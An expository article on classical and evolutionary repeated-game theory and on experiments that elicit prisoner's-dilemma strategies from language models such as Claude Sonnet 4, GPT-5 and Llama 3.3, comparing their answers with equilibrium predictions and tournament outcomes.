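# Language models as players in repeated games: where classical and evolutionary game theory fit and where they fail

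## What repeated-game theory assumes about a player

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. In a repeated game, the same participants meet many times, so they can reward or punish each other for earlier choices. Economists use repeated games to study how rival firms keep prices high without a written agreement, and biologists use them to study how cooperation can arise among organisms that cannot enforce promises. Researchers have recently begun to study large language models as players too. These are programs, like those behind ChatGPT, that have learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text.

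Repeated-game theory makes exact predictions about what a player will do if it reasons well about its own interest, and about which behaviour will spread in a population if players imitate success. A language model does not obviously fit either description. It learned from human writing, some of it about these games, and its developers did not build it to collect points in them. Experiments can test how well the predictions hold for such a player, but interpreting the results requires a fairly exact account of what the theory assumes.

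### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of this game with the payoffs below, and *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) uses the same payoffs. Each cell shows what the player choosing the row receives.

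| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (R, reward) | 0 (S, sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (T, temptation) | 1 (P, punishment) |

A game of this shape is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Researchers usually also require that 2R > T + S (here, 6 > 5), so that two players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

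In a single round, if the other player cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other player defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defection yields more in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates, and a player who wants the higher payoff does not need to guess what the other will do. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which means a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. It gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3.

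### When the game may go on

Suppose a repeated game stops after each round with probability w and continues with probability δ = 1 − w. If δ = 0.9, the expected length is ten rounds, but the players never know whether a given round is the last. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that gives a move, or a probability of each move, for every possible history of play.

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
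| Always cooperate | Cooperate whatever has happened |
| Always defect | Defect whatever has happened |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | As tit-for-tat, but now and then cooperate after a defection |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate until the other player defects once, then defect for ever |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Repeat the last move after a payoff of 5 or 3, change it after 1 or 0 |
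| Forgiver | Cooperate, except just after cooperating with a player who defected |

Grim trigger carries the harshest punishment on the list, and for that reason theorists use it to find out when cooperation can last at all. Take a player who faces it. By cooperating in every round the player earns R each time, and the expected total is R/(1 − δ). By defecting now it earns T once and then, since the other player will never cooperate again, P in every later round, which comes to T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

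R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the right-hand side is 2/4. If the chance of another round is at least one half, neither of two players using grim trigger can gain by defecting first, so their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The threat is also credible, because the best reply to a player who will defect in every later round is to defect.

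That condition omits S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, because it assumes a player who is certain that the other uses grim trigger. A less confident player has to weigh the risk of receiving S. Let δ be 0.75 and let the other player use either grim trigger or always defect. Grim trigger then earns an expected 12 against itself and 3 against always defect, while always defect earns 8 against grim trigger and 4 against itself. Grim trigger has the higher expected payoff when the probability of facing grim trigger exceeds one fifth. This required probability rises to one half at δ = 0.6 and to one at δ = 0.5. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) surveyed laboratory experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* and found that human cooperation tracks this kind of robustness to doubt more closely than it tracks the threshold on δ alone.

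Under the folk theorem, if players are patient enough (high δ), an equilibrium can support any combination of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives each player at least what it could secure against the worst the other can do. Steady cooperation, steady defection and many patterns in between are therefore all compatible with the theory.

When the discount factor δ is 0.9, cooperation and defection can both be equilibrium play, so seeing a language model do either is weak evidence for or against the theory. A sharper test is to check whether the model's behaviour changes as δ crosses the threshold for sustaining cooperation, or to use a game with a known end.

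### Ten known rounds

If both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds, the argument for cooperation seems to fail. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect, as they would in a single game. In the ninth round both can foresee this, and since nothing they do will change the tenth round, they defect in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Theorists call this backward induction. It implies that two rational players, each of whom knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows it, and so on, will each earn 1 point per round instead of the 3 they would earn if both cooperated.

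People do not play this way. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) called the result disturbing because players in a very large number of experiments had cooperated for at least part of the game and earned more than they would have in equilibrium. They explain this cooperation by keeping the assumption that players are rational and relaxing the assumption about what players know about each other.

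Suppose a player believes that its partner in a ten-round game uses grim trigger with probability q and always defects with probability 1 − q. If the player defects in the first round, it can earn at most 14 points against grim trigger and 10 against the defector. If it cooperates in the first round, continues as long as its partner does, and defects in round ten regardless, it earns 32 against grim trigger and 9 against the defector. Opening with cooperation therefore risks 1 point to gain 18, so it is the better choice whenever q exceeds 1/19, or a little over 5%.

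Kreps and his colleagues analysed the harder case in which the partner is also thinking ahead. One player, Column, allows a small probability that the other, Row, can play only tit-for-tat. Row is in fact an ordinary payoff-maximiser. If Row ever makes a move that tit-for-tat would not make, Column learns this, and backward induction leads both to defect in every remaining round. Row therefore has a motive to keep playing like tit-for-tat while enough rounds remain, and Column does well to cooperate with a player who behaves that way, whatever the reason. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit. This limit depends on the payoffs and on the probability Column initially assigns to Row being limited to tit-for-tat, but not on the length of the game. The argument still works if Column knows that Row is an ordinary player, as long as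 Row is not sure that Column knows.

The ceiling is loose, as the paper notes. With the payoffs used here and a 10% chance of a tit-for-tat partner, the proof makes Row's cooperation certain only while more than 62 rounds remain, provided Column has kept cooperating, so it doesn't guarantee any cooperation in a ten-round game. For short games, the case for cooperation rests on the simpler point about beliefs. The reputation explanation has some support from laboratory experiments with humans. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993) reports experiments that varied players' chance to build a reputation and their beliefs about their opponents, and the responses strongly supported the prediction. Uncertainty about the game's length can also matter. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the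 number of rounds makes cooperation possible in equilibrium.

Some philosophers have objected to backward induction itself. It requires players to expect defection in the last rounds even after a long run of cooperation, but a player whose partner has just cooperated eight times might reasonably wonder whether the partner reasons as the argument assumes. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (Cambridge University Press, published online in 2022) defends the argument for ideally rational players but stresses that its implications for ordinary, imperfect players are limited.

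A player that knows the game lasts ten rounds earns more by defecting in the last one, whatever it believes about its partner. Defecting earns 5 points rather than 3 if the partner cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the partner defects, and the partner has no later round in which to respond. Pal and colleagues make the same observation about their ten-round games. A language model that cooperates in the first nine rounds may therefore be maximising its points given some belief about the other player, but it is not doing so if it cooperates in the tenth.

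### What the payoffs stand for

Points, however, may not be what a player values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the field in terms of the players' own preferences, or utilities. The numbers in the table are supposed to sum up everything a player cares about in each outcome, including money, fairness, guilt, and the other player's welfare. If an experimenter writes down points and the player cares about something else, the table describes a different game from the one being played.

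A player might value the other's points exactly as much as its own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to this player, mutual defection 2, and either of the mixed outcomes 5. Cooperating brings 6 rather than 5 if the other cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other defects. Cooperation therefore dominates in every round, including the last, so the player is rational to cooperate and is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Last-round cooperation refutes the joint claim that a player is rational and wants only its own points, but we can't tell from the experiment alone which part is wrong.

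Utilities also have no natural unit. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change their meaning, just as converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change how hot something is. If payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become 500, 300, 100 and 0, the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) is still one half, and the dominance argument and the backward induction still hold. Money fits less well, since a second million may matter less to a person than the first, but the assumption that scale doesn't matter has held up reasonably well at laboratory stakes. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no statistically significant effect of payoff scale in their pooled data, and they cite an experiment in which cooperation did not change when the researchers expressed the payoffs in cents instead of dollars.

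### Copying in place of reasoning

Evolutionary game theory arrives at many of the same strategies without assuming that players reason. It describes a population whose members play each other, each with a fixed strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* states the rule that members with higher payoffs reproduce more rapidly. Reproducing means having offspring in biology and being imitated in models of culture, where people adopt what seems to be working for others.

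The earlier example with δ = 0.75 also applies to a large population in which some members play grim trigger, the rest always defect, and pairs form at random. Grim trigger earns a higher average payoff and spreads when more than a fifth of the population plays it, and it dies out below that share. The arithmetic is the same as for the doubtful player, but the fifth is now a share of the population instead of a degree of belief, and no member has to believe anything. A strategy's payoff here measures how fast it multiplies, and a separate quantity, the selection intensity β, sets how strongly a difference in payoff affects who gets copied.

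Evolutionary game theory demands far less of the individual player than classical theory does. It still assumes that a strategy stays the same between encounters, that it is copied intact, and that strategies with higher payoffs in the game under study are copied more often. The last assumption fits language models poorly. Developers select among versions of a model and users switch from one model to another, but hardly anyone bases these choices on a model's score in a prisoner's dilemma.

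### How people respond to the chance of another round

Human players are the natural comparison, and with practice they come to roughly resemble the player the theory assumes. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They found that δ makes little difference in the first repeated game people play. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising it from 0.105 to 0.895 lifts first-round cooperation from about 49% to 62% in that game, but from about 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. Cooperation also depends on whether it can be an equilibrium. In the seventh game, 14% of first moves were cooperative where it could not be an equilibrium and 49% where it could, though some treatments where it could still saw very little cooperation. Three strategies (always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat) account for most of the play, while win-stay, lose-shift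 is rare despite its success in simulations. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó used games of fixed length as controls and found that the effect of the future closely followed the theory. Other comparisons of fixed and random endings have been less clear-cut, but cooperation regularly collapses near a known end.

### How a language model comes to play

A language model takes in and produces text, so the researcher has to describe the game in a written prompt. Pal and colleagues told the model that it was interacting with another agent over several rounds, that each of them could choose L or R, and how many points each combination would bring. L stood for cooperation and R for defection, but the prompt used neither word and did not mention prisoners. They also told the model that the final reward was the total number of points, reported what both sides had done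 in the previous round, and asked for a single letter with no explanation.

The model then computes a probability for each possible continuation, and software draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Pal and colleagues set it to zero for four of their five models, which makes answers nearly but not entirely repeatable. They asked each model each question 50 times. Studies like this measure a model's tendency to cooperate by counting which letters it answers with.

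A language model retains nothing between requests, so ordinary computer code has to keep the score, write the history into each new prompt and read the reply. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this surrounding code the harness, and it determines what the player remembers. In the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran, the prompt for each round lists every earlier move and its points. Among the other experiments in their review, one showed the model only the latest round and presented the game as an investment deal, another had models play 100 rounds against an opponent that cooperated at random, and a third asked for a whole strategy in plain language, which a model then translated into a computer program. The experiments therefore measure a model together with a prompt, a memory and a temperature, and results from two set-ups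 may disagree even when the model is the same.

The biggest difference from experiments with people is the reward. People usually play for money, but a model's points are only numbers in the prompt. Playing does not change the model's parameters, and the model ordinarily gains no practice unless the researcher includes earlier games in the prompt. People needed several games before δ had much effect on them. If a model maximises points, it does so because its training has disposed it to pursue stated goals, or because its training text contains many examples of players who maximise points.

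Applying the theory to a language model requires several assumptions, each of which can fail separately. One is that the payoffs are the player's utilities, so the model's choices are aimed at the points in the prompt. Wording must also be irrelevant, so that two prompts with the same numbers produce the same play whether they mention prisoners, prices or the letters L and R, in English or in Vietnamese. The strategy has to be stable, with the same rule governing the model's moves on another day or against a different partner. A rational player also best-responds to its beliefs. Accurate beliefs are not enough for this, since a model might forecast the other side's next move correctly and still choose a move that does badly against it. Finally, the player looks ahead, weighing later rounds while they exist and noticing when none are left.

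## Five models asked for their move after every possible round

A record of play is often not enough to identify the rule a player is using. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger, Forgiver and always cooperate all cooperate in every round when they meet each other, so even a hundred rounds of mutual cooperation can't distinguish them. Their moves differ only after someone defects. Pal and colleagues therefore asked their models directly for a move in every case, including cases the models might never have reached in their own play.

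The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B, and published the results in January 2026. Each model chose an opening move and a move after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers sent each question as a separate request and supplied the previous round themselves. For example, they might tell Claude that it had just defected against a cooperator, although it had made no such move. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

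| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After it cooperated and the other defected | After it defected and the other cooperated | After both defected | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift (roughly) |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver |
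| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat (roughly) |

Dividing each count by 50 gives five probabilities of cooperating. Together they make up a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the outcome of the previous round. In the order of the table's columns, tit-for-tat is (1; 1, 0, 1, 0), grim trigger is (1; 1, 0, 0, 0), win-stay, lose-shift is (1; 1, 0, 0, 1) and Forgiver is (1; 1, 0, 1, 1). Grim trigger needs only one round of memory even though it punishes for ever, because its own defections keep the game from returning to mutual cooperation.

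The models largely agree on the first three columns. They cooperate in the first round, keep cooperating while the other player does, and defect after being exploited. They differ in what they do after exploiting a cooperator and after mutual defection. GPT-4o never cooperates in either case, while Claude always does.

Fifty identical answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because four of the models ran at temperature zero. The repetitions mostly show that a model gives the same reply to the same prompt, and can't show how it would reply to a slightly different one.

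### Partners and rivals

A memory-one strategy is a Nash equilibrium strategy if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. Pal and colleagues use two further classes. A partner is an equilibrium strategy that cooperates fully with its copy, and a rival is a strategy that never earns less than its opponent, against any opponent. Always defect is a rival. Grim trigger is a partner, and in a game without end it is also a rival, because an opponent can exploit it only once and a single round does not affect long-run payoffs. A known theorem shows that it is enough to check a strategy against the 32 memory-one strategies whose five numbers are all 0 or 1.

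In a game that never ends (w = 0), all five models' strategies are partners. Pal and colleagues note that such strategies take up a vanishingly small part of the space of memory-one strategies, and that the models produce them anyway. But with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the conditions for being a partner are easy to meet. If a strategy always defects after being exploited, an opponent who earns 5 in one round earns at most 1 in the next, so the opponent's average can't exceed 3. If the strategy also settles into mutual cooperation with a copy of itself, it earns 3 per round against that copy and is an equilibrium strategy, whatever it does in the last two columns of the table. This covers every model except Llama, which sometimes cooperates after being exploited. Llama's strategy still qualifies because it cooperates with a permanent defector only about 43% of the time, so the defector averages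 about 2.7.

With a stopping probability of just 0.01, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies remain equilibria. Claude's strategy shows why. Let Forgiver meet a player that always defects. Forgiver cooperates in the first round, so the defector earns 5. In the second round Forgiver retaliates and both earn 1. Mutual defection makes Forgiver cooperate again, so the defector earns 5 in the third round, and so on: 5, 1, 5, 1. If each round counts in proportion to the chance that the game gets that far, the defector's average per round is

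(1 − δ)(5 + δ + 5δ² + δ³ + …) = (5 + δ)/(1 + δ).

At δ = 1 this equals 3, the same as Forgiver earns against its copy. For every smaller δ it is more than 3, because the 5 comes first and the game may end before the 1. The defector averages 3.01 at δ = 0.99, 3.11 at δ = 0.9 and 3.67 at δ = 0.5.

GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness because it also always cooperates after mutual defection. Gemini's strategy fails instead because it sometimes defects in the first round, which lowers its average score against a copy of itself to 2.96. Forgiver averages 2.98 against Gemini, so either copy would gain by switching to Forgiver.

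A single defection against Forgiver brings T − R at once and costs R − P in the next round, after which Forgiver cooperates again. Forgiver is therefore an equilibrium strategy when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

With Axelrod's payoffs the right-hand side is 2/2, or exactly 1. The finding that Claude plays an equilibrium in the endless game but in no other therefore depends on a coincidence in the payoffs, 5 + 1 = 2 × 3. Equilibrium is also a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't reflect the size of a miss, which is tiny at w = 0.01. A permanent defector gains a third of one per cent by exploiting Forgiver, and of a million memory-one opponents that Pal and colleagues drew at random, about 2% earned more than 3 against Forgiver.

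### Shorter games and costlier cooperation

Players should become less tolerant as a game gets shorter, and the theory can put a number on it. Take a strategy that behaves like grim trigger, except that after mutual defection it returns to cooperation with probability q. With q = 0 it is grim trigger itself, and with q = 1 it is win-stay, lose-shift. Let v be a permanent defector's average from a round in which this strategy cooperates, and u its average from a round in which it retaliates. Then

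v = 5(1 − δ) + δu and u = (1 − δ) + δ(qv + (1 − q)u).

Setting v to 3, what a cooperator would earn, gives q = 2 − 1/δ. This is the most tolerant a player can be without inviting exploitation. The limit is 99% at w = 0.01, 89% at w = 0.1, 75% at w = 0.2 and zero at w = 0.5.

Pal and colleagues tried these four values by adding one line to the prompt, telling the model that the interaction ends after each round with probability w. Claude's answers didn't change. GPT-5's moved in the predicted direction. As w rose, it cooperated in 50, 49, 50 and 32 of 50 answers after mutual defection, and in 43, 42, 39 and 9 of 50 after exploiting the other player. But it stayed above the ceiling every time, so a permanent defector could still have profited from it.

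Gemini opened with cooperation less often as w rose, from 49 times at w = 0.01 to either 10 or 23 times at w = 0.5. Two tables in the paper's supplement give different counts for the same experiment. The tables also differ on how often GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection as w rose, with 17, 17, 30 and 13 times in one and 41, 13, 27 and 28 times in the other. Neither series falls steadily, but both stay under the ceiling until w reaches 0.5, so GPT-4o's strategy is an equilibrium for the three smaller values whichever table is right.

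Llama's response is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. Without the added line, it was the most generous of the five after being exploited. With the line, it switched to grim trigger at all four values of w, even 0.01. A stopping probability of 1% means a hundred rounds on average, probably more than most readers would take "several rounds" in the original prompt to mean, so if anything Llama had reason to become more tolerant. It seems to have reacted to the mention of an ending rather than to the probability.

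Claude's answers depended on whether the game had a future, but not on how long that future was likely to be. In a separate treatment, the prompt described a single encounter and ruled out any further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 then never cooperated in 50 attempts each, Gemini cooperated 8 times, and Llama cooperated all 50 times. The experiment included no stopping probability above 0.5. At 0.5, grim trigger is exactly at its threshold, so cooperation is still just possible in equilibrium. The experiment therefore did not test whether these models would stop cooperating at 0.6 or 0.8, as a player who follows the theory would.

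In another set of treatments, Pal and colleagues raised x, the number of points a player gave up by cooperating, from 0 to 10 in steps of one. A player earned 10 points for mutual cooperation, 0 for cooperating with a defector, 10 + x for defecting on a cooperator and x for mutual defection, so defecting earned x points more than cooperating, whatever the other player did. At x = 0 a player's choice has no effect on its own points, and at x = 10 mutual defection gives as many points as mutual cooperation, so the game is not a dilemma at either value.

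The condition for Forgiver becomes δ ≥ x/(10 − x), so at w = 0.01 it is an equilibrium strategy only up to x = 4, which matches the classification in the paper's supplement. Claude gave the same answers for every x from 0 to 9, so its play stopped being an equilibrium as x rose. At x = 9, with almost no chance of the game stopping, a permanent defector could exploit it for an average of 14 points a round.

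The other models did adapt, in different ways. GPT-4o cooperated after mutual defection in 47 of 50 answers at x = 1 but only 5 at x = 2, and the count stayed near zero after that. GPT-5's count fell more gradually, from 50 at no cost to around 20 at the higher costs, though it kept opening with cooperation until x = 10. Gemini opened with cooperation 50 times at x = 0 and 5 times at x = 9. How often Llama cooperated after being exploited varied with no pattern that the cost could explain: 43 times at x = 1, 13 at x = 2, 30 at x = 3, 5 at x = 5 and 47 at x = 10, where cooperation no longer benefits the pair.

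### Winning without being in equilibrium

Pal and colleagues also entered the five strategies in round-robin tournaments, one for each of 15 treatments. They calculated what each strategy would earn per round against each of the five, including its own copy, and ranked the totals, without having the models play. They report that Claude won 12 of the 15 tournaments and never finished below third. However, the tables in their supplement show Claude first in seven tournaments, two of them ties, and fourth or fifth in four others. It finishes last at w = 0.5 and again at x = 9.

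Claude's seven wins are still the best record of the five, even though its strategy is not an equilibrium in four of those seven. Both can be true because testing for an equilibrium means looking for the opponent that would profit most, while a tournament total depends only on the opponents that take part.

In the tournament for the original prompt, every strategy except Gemini's opens with cooperation, so those four earn exactly 3 from one another. The ranking depends on how well they recover when Gemini opens with a defection, which it does 18% of the time. Forgiver retaliates once, is then ready to cooperate, and averages 2.98 against Gemini. GPT-4o's grim trigger never returns to cooperation and averages 2.85.

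If a player who always defects had joined this tournament, which used w = 0.01, Forgiver would have earned about 0.50 points per round against it, because Forgiver keeps offering cooperation every other round. Grim trigger would have lost only the first round and earned 0.99 per round. GPT-4o's strategy would have risen from fourth place to first, with 15.84 points to Forgiver's 15.48. The defector would have finished last with about 13 points, despite beating Forgiver by a wide margin in their own game. Forgiver's win among the original five therefore depended on the absence of such an opponent.

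### One more sentence in the prompt

Nine more treatments each added one sentence to the original prompt. Some of these gave the model a different goal, so the theory would predict a change of strategy. All five models defected after every outcome when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible, though GPT-5 and Llama made a few exceptions in the opening round. When told to be a saint, four of the models always cooperated, but Llama still retaliated every time the other player exploited it.

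Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt stopped Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o from ever opening with cooperation, which they had done in 50, 41 and 50 of 50 answers without it. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation every time. The original prompt already told the models that their final reward was the total number of points they accumulated, so the addition changes nothing for a player of the kind that game theory describes. A human reader might take it as a hint that the person asking wants ruthless play, and three of the models responded as if they had taken it that way.

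The instruction also backfired, lowering every model's score. In the tournament between the strategies from this treatment, the three models that had switched to defection each scored 6.78 points, GPT-5 scored 7.69, and Llama scored 8.97. Under the original prompt, every model had scored more than 14.5.

Pal and colleagues conclude from this treatment and the others that a prompt can easily steer the models' strategies. This also affects how to read the equilibrium results, because always defect is an equilibrium strategy and Forgiver is also one in the endless game. Claude therefore passes the equilibrium test both with and without the extra sentence, even though its first moves are opposite. Knowing that Claude passes is little help in predicting its first move next time. Even "Play like a pro", which seems to favour neither cooperation nor defection, changed the models' strategies. With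 that instruction, the number of times Claude cooperated after exploiting a cooperator fell from 50 in 50 to 5, and Llama switched to grim trigger.

### A known tenth round

The five models also played 15 actual games of ten rounds, one for each pair of models and one for each model against its own copy, with the full history in the prompt. When the prompt gave the length as at least ten rounds, all five cooperated in every round. When it gave the length as ten rounds, only GPT-5 defected, always in the tenth round. The other four cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round would have earned them two more points and no opponent could have retaliated.

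None of the models reasoned all the way back to the first round, and Pal and colleagues conclude that none of them used backward induction. GPT-5 was right not to use it against the other models. By defecting in the tenth round, it scored 32 points in each of those games, compared with the 30 it would have scored by cooperating throughout. If it had also defected in the ninth round and the other model had retaliated, it would have scored 30 too. When GPT-5 played its own copy, both defected in the tenth round and scored 28. Either could have scored 30 by defecting a round earlier, which is the first step of the unravelling argument, but neither did.

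The evidence is limited because there was only one game per pair, and GPT-5 was the only model run with high reasoning effort. But the contrast between the two prompts does link GPT-5's last move to knowing when the game would end.

### A second round of memory

All the strategies so far come from questions about a single previous round. Treating them as strategies for a whole game assumes that earlier rounds make no difference. Pal and colleagues collected data that can test this assumption, though they used it for another purpose. They asked the same models for a move after every possible pair of rounds, which took 21 questions, including those for the opening rounds. They used these longer histories because researchers have published much less about strategies with a longer memory, so the models would have had less to imitate.

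The round before the last one barely changes GPT-4o's answers, which remain close to grim trigger, but it changes Claude's considerably. When the prompt showed only that Claude had just exploited a cooperator, Claude cooperated all 50 times. When the prompt also showed the round before, Claude cooperated all 50 times if the other player had exploited it in that earlier round, and never in the three other cases. After mutual defection, Claude cooperated unless the other player had exploited it in the earlier round, in which case it never did.

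These changes alter the result of the worked example. Against a permanent defector, Claude now cooperates once and defects twice before trying again. The defector earns a repeating 5, 1, 1, which averages 2.33 in a long game, so always defecting earns less than cooperating if δ is above roughly 0.62. Llama changed in the opposite direction. With two rounds of memory, it repeatedly cooperates twice with the defector and then retaliates once, so the defector earns 5, 5, 1 and averages 3.67. In games with even a slight chance of stopping, Claude's one-round strategy had failed the equilibrium test and Llama's had passed. With two rounds of memory and a stopping probability of practically zero, Claude's strategy is a partner, as are those of GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Llama's is not an equilibrium.

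The label Forgiver also stops fitting. Against an opponent who defects in the first two rounds and cooperates from then on, Forgiver would be cooperating again by the third round. Claude's two-round answers imply that it would defect in the third round and, having exploited a cooperator, keep defecting for as long as the opponent kept cooperating. The two predictions differ because one takes an extra round of history into account, and the data don't show which describes Claude in a real game, where it would see more than two rounds.

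### Strategies inferred from whole games

The older approach infers a model's rule from finished games. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play games of 100 rounds against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability, which they varied from zero to one across games. They repeated each game 100 times. None of the models tended to defect first. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more cooperative than people usually are, and forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated.

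They used strategy frequency estimation to identify the strategies behind the moves. The researcher lists candidate strategies, and the method computes how probable the observed moves would be if the player followed each one with occasional mistakes. It then searches for the mix of candidates that makes the data most probable. Economists developed the method to study people and still use it for that. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), for instance, applies it to 234 people who played either a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or another person.

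The method can identify only strategies on its list of candidates. Fontana and colleagues chose eight that cover more than three quarters of the play in earlier human experiments, and Forgiver is not among them. If a model had played exactly as Claude answered, the method would have described it as some blend of other strategies.

Estimation also needs games in which the candidate strategies behave differently. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, report that the small model Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated with a fixed partner for 100 rounds and collected 300 points, so the partner must have cooperated throughout too. Any strategy that never defects first would have produced the same record. The random opponents in the study by Fontana and colleagues avoid this problem, since they soon produce all four outcomes. But a random opponent's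 next move doesn't depend on the player's moves, so the best reply is to defect every time, and a model that defects for this reason will look hostile even if it would reciprocate with a partner who responds.

Whole games do show effects of history that answers about single rounds could not have predicted. Fontana and colleagues compared a prompt containing the last ten rounds with one containing the entire game. The opponent always defected, so the only sensible reply was to defect. According to the review by Pal and colleagues, Llama 2 began to cooperate unconditionally after about round 50 when the prompt contained the entire game.

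A model may also misread a long history, which could explain a strange move late in a game. Before running their games, Fontana and colleagues quizzed the models on the rules, past moves and running totals. Accuracy was mostly between 80% and 100%, but only after the researchers had put the totals into the prompt, because Llama 2 was poor at adding them up. Asking about a single round largely avoids this problem.

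With newer models, more history doesn't always change the move. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives an example from Llama 4 Scout in the traveller's dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both choose high numbers, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other. With two past rounds in the prompt, the model's stated reason for cooperating was the risk of retaliation in the next round. With 80 rounds, it still cooperated, but its explanation described a settled pattern and appealed to tit-for-tat. The stated reasons changed with the length of the history, though they may not reflect what produced the choice.

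Experimenters who study people also have to choose between asking subjects for a strategy and watching them play, and the two methods agree fairly well. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites two studies of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the strategies people stated resembled those estimated from their round-by-round play. It also cites a survey of other experiments, most of which found similar behaviour under both methods, but notes that asking could still change what people do. The paper's own subjects played ordinary rounds for practice before choosing a strategy, then watched that strategy play.

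The models had no such practice, and each answer came from a separate request with an invented history. The ten-round games of Pal and colleagues confirm only the first two columns of the table, because no player defected before the last round. Scripted opponents would produce the missing cases. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) sets GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 against four of them, including one that always defects, for ten rounds at a time. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses the same kind of game and varies the format in which the model sees its history. However, it measures average payoffs and cooperation rates, which don't show what outcome preceded each move. With a record of each move, ten rounds between Claude Sonnet 4 and an opponent that always defects would be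 enough to see whether Claude retaliates for one round, as its first set of answers implies, or for two.

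## Tournaments in which successful models and strategies multiply

Around 1980, Axelrod invited academics, and later readers of computer magazines, to submit programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every program played every other program, a copy of itself and an opponent that moved at random, and the highest average score won. Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, which won the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 63. Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, it doesn't try to outscore its opponent, and it is simple. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original code of the 63 programs working again and ran the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto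 Borufsen won about 31%, so another program might have won Axelrod's tournament by chance. They also found that the original entrants were unusually favourable opponents for tit-for-tat.

A tournament with fixed entrants can't show what happens once people copy the winner. Researchers therefore ran evolutionary simulations, in which each strategy has to keep doing well as its opponents change. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, most of these simulations ended with a population of mutually cooperating strategies in which tit-for-tat prevailed.

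### Seven tournaments with language models

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) put language models into populations of this kind in seven tournaments with Axelrod's payoffs. Two tournaments used the older models GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and four used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the last, the two newer models played against Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. All five are small or early models that now have successors.

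In the first six tournaments, the models faced ten classic strategies. Four were tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies the other player. Gradual punishes each defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice. Prober defects in the second round to see how the opponent responds. One strategy alternates between cooperating and defecting, and another chooses at random. The most elaborate, called Bayesian, estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using and plays the best reply to the most likely one.

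In every round, each model received the rules, the payoffs, the stopping probability and the history of the current match, and was told to maximise its total score. It wrote a short explanation and then a letter, C or D. The seven tournaments produced 31,949 decisions by language models.

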